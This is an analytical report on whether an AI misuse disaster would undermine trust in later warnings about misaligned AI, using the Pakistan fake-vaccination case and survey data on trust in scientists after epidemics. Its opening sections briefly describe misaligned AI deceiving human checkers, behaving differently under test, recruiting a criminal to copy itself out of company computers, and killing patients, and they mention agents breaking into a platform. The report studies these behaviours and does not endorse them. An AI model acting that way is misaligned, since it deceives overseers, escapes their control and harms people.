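# Loss of public trust after an AI misuse disaster and its effect on later warnings about misaligned AI

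## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that criminals or propagandists could use AI to do harm on a large scale, and that the public would then stop believing the experts and companies associated with the technology. Too few people would then act on a later, true warning about a graver danger. No such sequence has yet run its full course, so the evidence for and against this scenario comes mostly from other fields in which an institution lost trust and a new warning followed, including epidemics, financial crises, intelligence failures, storm forecasting and nuclear accidents. In this report, a trust shock is an event that sharply lowers trust in an institution, a profession or an industry.

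### Misuse and misalignment

The scenario combines two different dangers. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for example by fraud or disinformation. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability), distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI system has the bad intent. A hacker who has a system help attack a power grid is misusing it. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong but that human checkers will accept. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include learned biases that nobody would call a plan.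 *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned system to an employee who uses legitimate access to an organization for some other purpose.

Real cases can mix misuse and misalignment. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest that a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers. The remedies still differ. Developers counter misuse by restricting access, watching for suspicious users and guarding the model from theft. To counter misalignment, they try to supervise training better and limit what the system could do if the training failed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the remedies can conflict, since many techniques for aligning a system with human goals plausibly raise the risk that people with bad goals will use it to cause a catastrophe.

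A misuse disaster is weak evidence about misalignment. A wave of AI-enabled fraud shows that the tools are powerful and that criminals have them, but it does not show whether an AI system would pursue aims of its own. People might draw all the right conclusions from the fraud and still know nothing about misalignment.

### Why the evidence comes second-hand

A fraud victim can see the empty bank account, whereas evidence of misalignment is more likely to be a test transcript, a pattern in a log, or a change in behavior when a system seems to recognize a test. Few people will see such material, and specialists have trouble interpreting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and that researchers still cannot reliably explain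 why a model produces a given output.

The other obstacle is outsiders' lack of access to information. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can rarely repeat the work. Companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast this with other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols before testing begins. An AI system used only inside a company produces no customer complaints or press reviews, so outsiders learn what the company decides to tell them. California's 2025 law on frontier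 AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and it sets up no independent check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that non-public information will matter more over time, partly because companies whose products criminals and hostile states already exploit may publish less about their systems to avoid helping other attackers. A misuse disaster could therefore leave outsiders with less evidence of their own just when they trust the companies least. By contrast, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who describe their internal use of AI can earn more trust than those who stay silent. This is a reasonable expectation, but the paper does not measure it.

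Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A warning about misaligned AI will probably come before the proof is complete. This makes it more dependent on trust, because its audience will have to judge the people giving it as well as what they say.

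### The chain of steps

The argument needs six things to happen in order.

1. **A disaster happens.** The harm has to be large and sudden enough for the whole public to notice. Thousands of small frauds over several years may cost as much and produce no shock.
2. **The public attributes it to AI.** Investigators have to find AI's part in the event and people have to accept the finding. This is harder for some disasters than for others. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help.
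3. **Trust falls in those who will later warn.** Distrust has to spread from the criminals, and from the company whose product they used, to others who resemble them: rival companies, university researchers, government institutes. This spread is called spillover. If the blame stays with the culprits, or if researchers get credit for having predicted the disaster, the later warners lose nothing.
4. **A true warning comes.** Somebody has to detect the misaligned system and speak about it publicly while there is still time. If a company finds the evidence and buries it, public trust never comes into play.
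5. **The warning fails with its audience.** People may simply disbelieve it. They may take it as partisan, so that belief follows party more than evidence (polarization). Or they may believe it and conclude that nothing can be done (fatalism).
6. **Action fails or comes too late.** Public belief has to make a difference to the outcome. A regulator with the power to halt a system can act on evidence that most voters reject, and a government can ignore a danger that most voters accept.

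The whole chain can be no more probable than its least probable step. It also depends on an unstated condition, that trust stays low from the disaster until the warning. If trust recovers in two years, a warning in the fifth year will reach an audience with ordinary levels of trust.

The third and fifth steps are the most open to doubt. The public has to direct its anger at the people who later warn about misaligned AI, and that anger has to make the public less willing to believe them about misalignment, which is a different problem from misuse. The disaster and the anger themselves are easy to imagine.

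### Where the idea comes from

Parts of the argument are several years old. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) asked how AI systems far below human ability might add to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, which is something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves society less able to respond to one, even if it destroys nothing by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers.

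Their candidates include recommendation algorithms that polarize the public, disinformation, and realistic fake images and recordings. The fakes deceive people and also create a liar's dividend, which means that liars can dismiss true evidence as fake because convincing fakes are known to exist. Polarized voters may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a less informed public is more vulnerable to campaigns that erode trust in democratic institutions. Both effects weaken the response to later dangers. The pandemic was their closest example, because quarantine, masks and mass vaccination work best when people trust the authorities who ask for them.

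Their paper does not contain the full chain. They describe unaligned AGI as arising from an arms race in which states or companies skimp on safety. They mention eroded trust only among the general factors that weaken society's response to any threat. The damage they have in mind is also gradual and does not start with a single disaster. Their diagram of causes includes no estimates of how large the effects are, and they call comparisons based on it speculative.

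*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. Eroded trust contributes to the collapse in the paper's thought experiment, set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have polluted public debate for years, surveillance has changed how people regard their governments, and the economy is unstable. Then attackers use AI to black out power grids on three continents. Distrust caused by the earlier disinformation deepens social divisions and obstructs the effort to restore order. Markets crash, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

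This scenario follows the order that the chain requires: AI-made deception, then distrust, then an emergency that society handles badly because of the distrust. But the emergency is another act of misuse, and people can recognize a power failure without experts, so distrust hampers only their cooperation in responding. The argument about misaligned AI requires distrust to keep people from believing in a danger they cannot see. To the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. The paper calls for simulations to test its hypothesis, which for now rests on the plausibility of the scenario.

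### Whether a disaster would help instead

Many people who worry about misaligned AI expect a disaster to have the opposite effect. They hope for a "warning shot", which is a limited harm or a discovery that alerts society to a larger danger.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reject this hope because, they argue, people learn from an event only what they are prepared to learn. For a disaster to work as a warning, people must already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognize the event quickly, and be able to see what to do next. Suppose an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. Hospitals would report the deaths separately. One would blame a power failure, another a bad software update, and lawyers and grieving relatives would add their own theories. By the time investigators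 established the cause, much of the public would have settled on a different story or lost interest, and would find the next such report familiar.

Other skeptics set more conditions for a useful warning shot. It has to be likely, early enough to leave time for a response, viscerally felt, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, and advocates need to have a detailed policy ready. Few candidates meet all these conditions. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, led to shortages and panic buying, so people would certainly feel the effects of a similar attack using AI. But the most likely political response would be a demand for more AI in cyber defense. An AI-assisted epidemic would probably lead to a similar demand for AI in medicine.

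*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closest to the misuse scenario. In its example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and the AI companies reply that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better defense. The public disregards the warning about AI itself because it has concluded that the danger is terrorists, not because it has stopped trusting the people who warn about misalignment. Misplaced blame and lost trust are separate ways a disaster could lead to inaction, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

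The supplement's historical case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks before 2020. COVID-19, which may have come from such a leak, then killed millions, and as of August 2025 the research continued largely unchecked worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the pandemic may have made the problem harder to address, because the subject became more politicized. They acknowledge that people who are prepared for a disaster can also use it to advance their goals. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government did so, although that government was largely unrelated to the attacks.

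Another, more hopeful reply is that no disaster is necessary. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years without one, and quickly since the start of 2026. On this view, most people who seem indifferent have not been paying attention, and smaller events can change that, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politicians also have a personal stake that they lack with most hazards, since a single AI failure could kill them too. Proponents prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had set one off. That comparison fits their case poorly, because the governments that grasped it first responded by trying to build the bomb, and serious talk of international control came after Hiroshima.

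Both camps focus on whether an event would capture attention and what people would conclude about AI. They say much less about how it would affect the credibility of the people who give warnings. Hostility to AI development counts as a success on the skeptics' checklist, but hostility to an industry can easily extend to what its scientists say, including their warnings.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, keeps these two effects apart. The belief that a danger is real, after a warning, is

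P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(warning | real) × P(real) + P(warning | not real) × P(not real)].

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that people support costly action when they think a danger is more than 30% likely, and that they initially think it is 10% likely. They also think that experts would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such situations, the danger would be real in 10, and experts would warn about it in 8 of those. They would also issue false warnings in 9 of the 90 safe situations. A warning would therefore be true in 8 cases out of 17, or 47%, which is above the 30% threshold, so people would support action.

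Now let a disaster destroy the experts' reputation, so that the public thinks they would issue a false warning half the time. The 90 safe situations now produce 45 false warnings, the warning is true in 8 cases out of 53, and belief reaches only 15%. The experts and their evidence may be exactly as good as before. (Frequent false warnings might produce the same loss of belief with no disaster at all, which is the false-alarm effect that researchers have studied in storm forecasting.)

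But the disaster may also have persuaded people that AI is dangerous. If it has raised their starting belief to 25%, the distrusted warning increases it to 35%, and they act after all.

| Situation | Belief before the warning | Expected rate of false warnings | Belief after the warning | Action above 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster, trusted warner | 10% | 10% | 47% | Yes |
| Disaster lowers trust only | 10% | 50% | 15% | No |
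| Disaster lowers trust and raises concern | 25% | 50% | 35% | Yes |

A disaster can thus lower trust in the warner and raise belief in the danger, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. With the distrusted warner, people's belief before the warning has to be at least about 21% for the warning to produce action. If the disaster had raised it only to 15%, the warning would have raised it to 22%, which is too low for action. The kind of disaster also matters, because people who blame it entirely on those who misused the AI have no reason to raise their estimate of misalignment.

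The same arithmetic covers the other ways a warning can fail. If half the public trusts the experts and half does not, one warning leaves the first half at 47% and the second at 15%, so the country is divided even though everyone has heard the same evidence. Fatalism raises the threshold for action. If 30% is the right threshold when action is sure to succeed, people who think it has only an even chance of succeeding should require 60%, and even the trusted warning falls short at 47%.

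### Whom people distrust, and for what

Distrust has opposite effects on a warner, who says that a danger is real, and a reassurer, who says that things are safe. Suppose people think there is a 25% chance that a company's system is dangerous, and the company says it is safe. If they expect the company to say this 90% of the time when the system is safe and 20% of the time when it is dangerous, their estimate of the danger drops to 7%. If they expect the company to say it 90% of the time either way, their estimate stays at 25%. Losing trust in a reassurer therefore leaves people more worried than they would otherwise be, and possibly readier to support strict rules.

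Loss of trust after a misuse disaster would therefore weaken later warnings about misaligned AI only if people came to distrust those giving the warnings. Whether they would is hard to predict, because the same organization can both warn and reassure. A company may publish evidence that its model misbehaved in tests and, in the same document, describe the overall risk as low. Someone who distrusts the company can discount either statement.

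Whether people discount a company's warnings or its reassurances depends partly on whether they doubt its competence or its honesty. If it seems incompetent, they will discount both, because they think it can't tell a real danger from a harmless oddity. If it seems dishonest, their reaction depends on the motive they suspect. People who think a company exaggerates dangers to advertise the power of its products will ignore its warnings. People who think it hides bad news will give its reassurances no weight but find its warnings unusually persuasive. Suppose they believe that such a company would admit a real danger only 40% of the time and would announce an unreal one 2% of the time. Its warning would raise a belief of 10% to 69%, well above the 47% that the trusted experts achieved. If a survey finds low trust in AI companies but doesn't ask what people distrust them to do, the respondents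 might either ignore a company's warning or find it unusually persuasive.

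## Pakistan after the CIA's fake vaccination campaign

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. After this became public, fewer parents in parts of the country had their children vaccinated, although the health workers who came to their doors had no connection with the CIA. Two steps of the argument about AI happened here in order. Distrust spread from the culprit to people who resembled it, and some of the public then rejected those people's sound advice.

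### The operation and its exposure

By the summer of 2010 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad. It suspected that bin Laden lived there and wanted proof before sending soldiers into another country. It could get that proof by comparing DNA from the children in the compound with a sample from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited Shakil Afridi, the health official in charge of the Khyber tribal area, to run a free hepatitis B campaign. It is still disputed whether he knew whom he was working for. He hired low-ranking health workers who did not know the purpose, and in March 2011 they started in a poor neighborhood, which made the project look authentic. The vaccine normally takes three doses, with a month between the first two. In April, when the second dose was due there, Afridi moved the team to the wealthy suburb where the compound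 stood.

The Guardian exposed the operation on July 11, 2011, ten weeks after American special forces killed bin Laden. According to its report, which Common Dreams (2011) republished, a nurse got into the compound. *He Led the CIA to bin Laden—and Unwittingly Fueled a Vaccine Backlash* (Mullaney and Hassan, 2015) instead reports that a woman at the gate told Afridi that nobody was home, and that he left with only a telephone number. Neither account confirms that the CIA got the DNA it wanted.

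The campaign deceived parents and health workers about its purpose, although the vaccine it gave children was real. For that reason, an American counterterrorism official later objected to the word "fake".

The deception soon harmed others. Afridi told investigators that he had met his American contacts through the charity Save the Children. The charity denied working with him or the CIA, but Pakistan still expelled the charity's six foreign staff. In January 2013, the deans of 12 American public health schools protested to President Obama. The CIA's director banned the operational use of vaccination programs that August, but the White House did not write to the deans about the ban until May 2014, almost three years after the campaign was exposed.

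### What the Taliban added

The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, opposed vaccines years before the CIA's fake campaign. In a 2014 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the American military academy West Point, Animesh Roul traces their opposition to 2006. That year, the cleric Maulana Fazlullah used an illegal radio station to tell listeners that polio drops were a plot to make Muslims impotent. His faction also called the polio campaigns Western espionage, a claim the CIA later made partly true. According to *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio*, militants in the northwest banned vaccination in 2007 and assassinated the head of the government's campaign in one district.

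After July 2011 the Taliban could point to a confirmed case of a vaccination campaign being used for spying. A religious edict of June 2012 warned that polio workers could be spies and cited Afridi as proof. The CIA's campaign had involved one doctor and the hepatitis B vaccine in one city, but the Taliban extended the accusation to polio workers throughout the country. They also kept repeating the old claims that vaccines sterilized Muslims and contained pig fat.

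The militants may not have believed all of their accusations. Closser and Jooma (2013), in *Why We Must Provide Better Support for Pakistan's Female Frontline Health Workers*, point out that the Taliban supported polio vaccination when it suited them politically, and argue that militants attacked the program partly because its importance to national leaders and international organizations was so widely publicized. Fazlullah's movement had agreed to support polio vaccination in a 2007 peace deal. But parents who heard the accusations had no way to know how sincere the militants were.

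### Measuring the fall in vaccination

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates the combined effect of the disclosure and the propaganda on vaccination. A working paper with the same title (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes the method most fully. The main data came from a government household survey that recorded the vaccinations of 18,795 children aged up to two, born between January 2010 and July 2012. The study covers 115 districts with about 97% of Pakistan's population, but excludes the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the fighting was worst.

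A child's date of birth showed whether the parents had decided about vaccination before or after the news. Most children who received a first dose of the polio vaccine, or of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT), received it within three months of birth. Children born from July 2011 on therefore counted as exposed and those born before March 2011 as unexposed, and the main comparison left out the children in between. The first measles dose comes at nine months, so the comparison for that vaccine left out a full year of births.

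To gauge how much propaganda parents in each district were likely to hear and believe, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used the district's 2008 vote share for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won only about 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts.

Difference-in-differences estimates an event's effect by comparing changes over time in more and less exposed groups. Looking only at changes over time is not enough because vaccination might have been changing everywhere for other reasons, and comparing districts only after the event is not enough because Islamist strongholds might always have vaccinated less. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vaccination rate falls from 50% to 49% in districts with little Islamist support and from 40% to 32% in districts with a lot. The first group fell by 1 point and the second by 8, so the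 estimated effect of the greater exposure is a fall of 7 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

With more than a hundred districts and a separate group for each month of birth, the calculation becomes a regression:

vaccinated = β × (born after the disclosure × Islamist support) + birth-month effect + district effect + age effect + other controls + error

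First-dose vaccination rates fell more in districts with more Islamist support. Each additional standard deviation of support (a measure of how widely districts differ) was associated with an extra fall of 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 points for both DPT and measles. The average rates were 42%, 45% and 28% respectively, so these are proportional falls of 12% to 20%.

The published article reports a fall of 23% to 39%, which is the same effect measured across a wider gap in Islamist support. It compares a district at the 90th percentile of support with one at the 10th. These districts are roughly two standard deviations apart, so the figures nearly double. The difference is about 11 percentage points for each vaccine.

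Neither range measures a national decline. The method removes any change shared by all districts, so it would miss a loss of trust that was equal everywhere. There is little sign of such a loss in the raw figures, since vaccination hardly changed in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support.

The averages are low because the researchers counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and the share was even lower in the later survey. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suspect that parents overstate vaccination when they answer from memory. They also checked that families in Islamist strongholds had not become less likely than others to own a card. Still, the estimate leaves out polio drops given at the door but not entered on a card, so it measures a fall in recorded vaccination.

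### Other possible causes

Official records of the polio drives give no sign that vaccinators stopped coming. The number and size of the drives changed no differently in districts with more Islamist support than elsewhere, and the estimates barely moved when the researchers took the drives into account. The Taliban's campaign of killing vaccinators did not begin until July 2012, the month the youngest children in the sample were born. Fear of the Taliban also does not seem to explain the fall in vaccination, which followed Islamist votes much more closely than it followed local fighting involving the Taliban.

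Vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had also shown no sign of diverging before the disclosure. When Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann controlled for mothers' schooling, access to health care, armed conflict and the local economy (measured by the brightness of night lights), the estimate for polio stayed between 4.4 and 5.9 points.

Anger at the United States is harder to separate from distrust of vaccinators. The raid on bin Laden's compound came ten weeks before the disclosure and outraged many Pakistanis, and American drones struck targets in the northwest throughout the period. NextBillion's *Pakistan Battles Polio, and Its People's Mistrust* (2013) describes a father in Karachi who had vaccinated his first three children but refused vaccination for the fourth because of both the CIA's campaign and the drones. In January 2013 that boy became the first child in the world crippled by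 polio that year.

These other grievances matter even more for the national count of polio cases, which people often cite as the harm done by the CIA's campaign. The militant commander who banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan in June 2012 demanded an end to drone strikes. *How Drone Strikes and a Fake Vaccination Program Have Inhibited Polio Eradication* (2017) reports that polio cases closely followed the number of drone strikes from 2004 to 2012, mostly before the campaign was disclosed. Human Rights Watch (2014) summarized a 2014 report in which an independent monitoring board refused to let the government blame security problems and concluded that the government could vaccinate the country's children if it wanted to. The comparison of districts is therefore much better evidence of lost trust than the national total. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support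 was associated with about 0.8 extra polio cases per district per year, nearly double the average, though the data cover only four years.

### Girls, doctors and recovery

Vaccination rates for the first doses of polio and DPT vaccine fell about 3 percentage points more for girls than for boys. The gap for measles was similar but too uncertain to rule out chance. The CIA's operation gave parents no reason to treat daughters differently, but the sterilization rumor was about girls in particular. The gap therefore suggests that some parents believed the false rumor as well as the true story.

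The distrust also extended to health care unrelated to vaccines. For each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, parents of sick children became 6 percentage points less likely to consult a doctor or another formal health worker, from an average of 92%. Use of traditional birth attendants rose by almost 4 points. An earlier draft, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2019), reports that, in opinion surveys, trust in government organizations also fell more where Islamist parties were strong.

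The effect on vaccination weakened within a few years at most. Children born in the first year after the disclosure remained less vaccinated, but the gap narrowed for those born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began carrying religious texts and videos that supported vaccines and bringing local clerics with them. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may explain the recovery, but they did not test it. The CIA's promise came a year later, so it can't have started the recovery.

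The militants have kept up their campaign for much longer. When Pakistan set out to vaccinate 24 million children in November 2026, gunmen killed two police officers on their way to guard a vaccination team. Militants still spread the claim about sterilization, according to ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026).

### How the accusers gained credibility

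A parent can't tell from experience whether a vaccine works, because a healthy child might have stayed healthy without it. Parents therefore have to judge the people who recommend vaccines and the people who condemn them, and the disclosure of the CIA's fake campaign changed how they judged both.

Bayes' rule shows how a true accusation can make a false one more believable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a parent thinks there is a 20% chance that the local cleric knows what foreigners are doing. If he does, his claim that spies use vaccination campaigns has an 80% chance of being true; if he is only repeating rumors, it has a 10% chance. Once a newspaper confirms the claim, the parent's estimate that the cleric knows what foreigners are doing should rise from 20% to 67%. The cleric also says that the vaccine sterilizes girls. The parent now has a reason to take that claim more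 seriously, despite having learned nothing about fertility.

Vaccination fell most where people distrusted or ignored the mainstream media and relied on religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings for news. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the CIA's operation widely and also defended vaccines, so if the facts alone had caused the decline, it should have been largest where people followed those media. The pattern suggests that retellings of the story reduced vaccination more than the facts did. The survey of news habits dates from 2013, after the operation was disclosed, so the disclosure may itself have changed where some people got their news.

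### How far the case resembles an AI misuse disaster

In Pakistan, distrust spread from a spy agency to nurses, and from one vaccine to others and then to doctors. After an AI fraud, distrust could likewise spread to researchers who had no part in it, especially if a political movement or rival industry already wanted to discredit them and could point to a real abuse. The people they warned, like Pakistani parents, would be unable to check the evidence themselves. The damage would probably be uneven, because the decline in Pakistan was concentrated where many people already sympathized with the accusers. That pattern looks more like a divided public than a general collapse of trust.

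The CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for spying, and health workers took part without knowing it. Parents who later suspected vaccinators of working for spies were wrong about them, but the suspicion had a real precedent. AI researchers would not normally face this problem. If criminals use a chatbot to empty bank accounts, the public gets no similar reason to distrust the people who test AI systems for misalignment. A closer parallel would be a government or company using safety tests as cover for spying on users. The Pakistani figures therefore probably overstate how far distrust would spread after an ordinary misuse disaster.

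The advice that parents refused also differs from a warning about misaligned AI. Polio was a familiar disease, and vaccination was a routine service that each household could decline. To accept a warning about misaligned AI, most people would have to believe in a danger they had never seen, but a regulator could act on the warning without every household's consent.

Vaccinators tell parents that polio is dangerous and that the drops are safe. The rumors cast doubt on the second message. Parents who believed them became afraid of the vaccine but still worried about their children's health. Much of the decline is therefore evidence of what happens when people stop trusting those who reassure them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be people refusing to use a system that its developer calls safe.

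## Trust in doctors and scientists after epidemics

In Pakistan, a spy agency gave people a real reason to suspect vaccinators. Epidemics are a better test of whether distrust spreads to experts who have deceived nobody. Scientists usually warn about the disease and help to end it, so one might expect the public to trust them more afterward. AI researchers would be in a similar position after a misuse disaster, since most of them would have had no part in causing it.

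### Epidemics before COVID-19

Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021), in *Revenge of the experts*, tested whether living through an epidemic changes how people see science years later. They combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with a database of epidemics since 1970. The database covers large outbreaks of cholera, Ebola and H1N1 flu, as well as episodes with as few as ten deaths.

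Research on political attitudes suggests that people form lasting views between the ages of 18 and 25. The study therefore measured exposure at those ages, as the share of the country's population that epidemics affected, averaged over the eight years. More than half of the respondents had no exposure at all. Within one country, an outbreak in 1985 would have reached some respondents at 20 and others at 40, and the method uses such differences. In simplified form, the regression is:

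trusts scientists = β × exposure at ages 18–25 + country effect + birth-year effect + country-specific age trend + personal characteristics + error

The country effect removes any difference shared by everyone in a country, such as Nigeria or Denmark, and the birth-year effect removes any difference between generations that is the same in every country.

The estimate of β was −3.454, and the highest exposure in the data was 0.032, or 3.2% of the population in an average year. Multiplying the two shows that a person with the highest exposure was 11 percentage points less likely to trust their country's scientists than a person with none. The average level of trust was 76%. Someone with a quarter of the highest exposure would be less than 3 points below an unexposed person.

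Exposure to epidemics damaged scientists' reputation for honesty more than their reputation for competence. At the highest exposure, belief that university scientists are open about who pays for their work was about 11 points lower, while belief that scientists can find out accurate information was about 5 points lower. Trust in science itself did not fall, and neither did trust in doctors, nurses or hospitals.

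The fall in trust came from people with little schooling in science. Trust in scientists was about 14 points lower at the highest exposure among people who had learned science only at primary school, if at all, but it did not fall among those who had studied it at secondary school. Eichengreen and his co-authors suggest that people who don't know how science works may take open disagreement between scientists for bias or dishonesty. They could not check this because they had no data on what scientists said during past epidemics. If they are right, AI researchers' frequent public disagreements about misalignment could lead people to distrust them too.

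The effect also lasts, since many respondents answered the survey decades after the epidemic, whereas the fall in vaccination in Pakistan weakened within a few years. The survey is therefore the best evidence that distrust can last until a later warning comes. But the effect was significant only for people who were young during the epidemic.

Recessions, riots or wars in the same years do not seem to explain the result, since controlling for them, if anything, made the estimates slightly larger. Other research on epidemics and trust in general is more mixed. Eichengreen and colleagues cite a study of Ebola in West Africa that found increased trust in government, especially where the government had responded strongly.

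### The early rise and later fall during COVID-19

COVID-19 at first raised trust in doctors and scientists. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethical standards as high or very high rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Reif, Guenther and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found an early rise in trust in science in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. By 2023, Gallup's figure for doctors had dropped to 56%, well below its level before the pandemic.

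For *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 443,455 adults across all 50 American states in 24 rounds. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell substantially in every social group they examined.

Most Americans still had at least some trust in doctors. In spring and summer 2023, 42% of respondents had a lot of trust, 47% had some, and only 11% had little or none. The survey began during the early surge of trust, so some of the decline was a return to normal.

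The method has weaknesses too. Participants came from online panels rather than a random sample, although the researchers used quotas and weighting to match the population. Most people in each round had not taken part in the previous one. Until August 2022 the survey asked how much people trusted doctors and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and after that it asked how much people trusted them to do what is right. This change probably matters little, because 4,001 people answered both versions and their answers were closely related (a correlation of 0.76), and trust was falling both before and after the switch.

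The apparent conflict between this decline and the finding that earlier epidemics left trust in doctors intact comes partly from how trust was counted. Eichengreen and his co-authors counted anyone with "some" trust as trusting, and by that rule about 89% of the Americans surveyed in mid-2023 still trusted doctors and hospitals. The pandemic mostly turned strong trust into moderate trust, which that rule does not count as a loss.

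Suspicion about motives was again common. Perlis and colleagues asked people with little or no trust for their reasons and had a language model sort 200 of the answers. Of these, 35% were about doctors or hospitals putting money before patients, and 27.5% were about poor care or negligence.

Personal contact seems to protect trust in doctors to some extent. Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that Americans still had high confidence in their own healthcare providers in August 2026, although their confidence in the country's health institutions had declined since President Trump's second term began. Few people will meet an AI researcher, so researchers who warn about misalignment can't count on the same protection.

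### The split between American parties

In an October 2025 survey of 5,111 American adults, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest, down from 87% in April 2020 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Almost all of the decline was among Republicans and people who lean Republican, where the share fell from 85% to 65%. Among Democrats, it fell from 91% to 90%.

Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists* reports that Republican confidence fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed roughly level since. A warning in 2025 would therefore have met about as much distrust among Republicans as one in 2021.

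It is less clear how much of this the pandemic caused. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, describes several other explanations. The long-running American General Social Survey suggests that the parties began to diverge on science between about 2005 and 2010. The political scientist James Druckman attributes part of the gap to voters changing sides. Religious people, who have tended to trust science less, moved toward the Republicans, and university graduates moved toward the Democrats. This can widen the gap between parties without anyone changing their mind about science. But voters changing sides cannot lower the national figure, which fell by 10 points, and it happens too gradually to explain most of a 22-point fall in 20 months.

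Scientists may have lost public trust partly because Americans lost confidence in institutions generally. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including police officers, business leaders and elected officials. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, says people often object more to the policies that follow from research than to the research itself. People who oppose regulation would have a reason to doubt warnings about misaligned AI even without an earlier disaster, since the obvious response is to regulate AI companies.

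The party that distrusts an institution can also change. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders (2026), in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*, report that 53% of Americans had little or no trust in federal information about education, up from 37% in 2019. They suggest that Trump's attempts to dismantle parts of the federal bureaucracy may have reduced confidence in the executive branch, particularly among Democrats. People also distinguish between an agency's staff and the political appointees who run it. In a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, respondents were significantly more confident in the information from career scientists at US health agencies than in the agencies' leaders (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*, 2026). A government institute that tests AI systems would probably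 face similar suspicion from whichever party was out of power.

### Countries where trust stayed high

The American decline is not typical of the world. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They scored trust from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) using 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, good intentions and openness. The average was 3.62, and no country's average was low. The United States ranked in the top third even after its decline.

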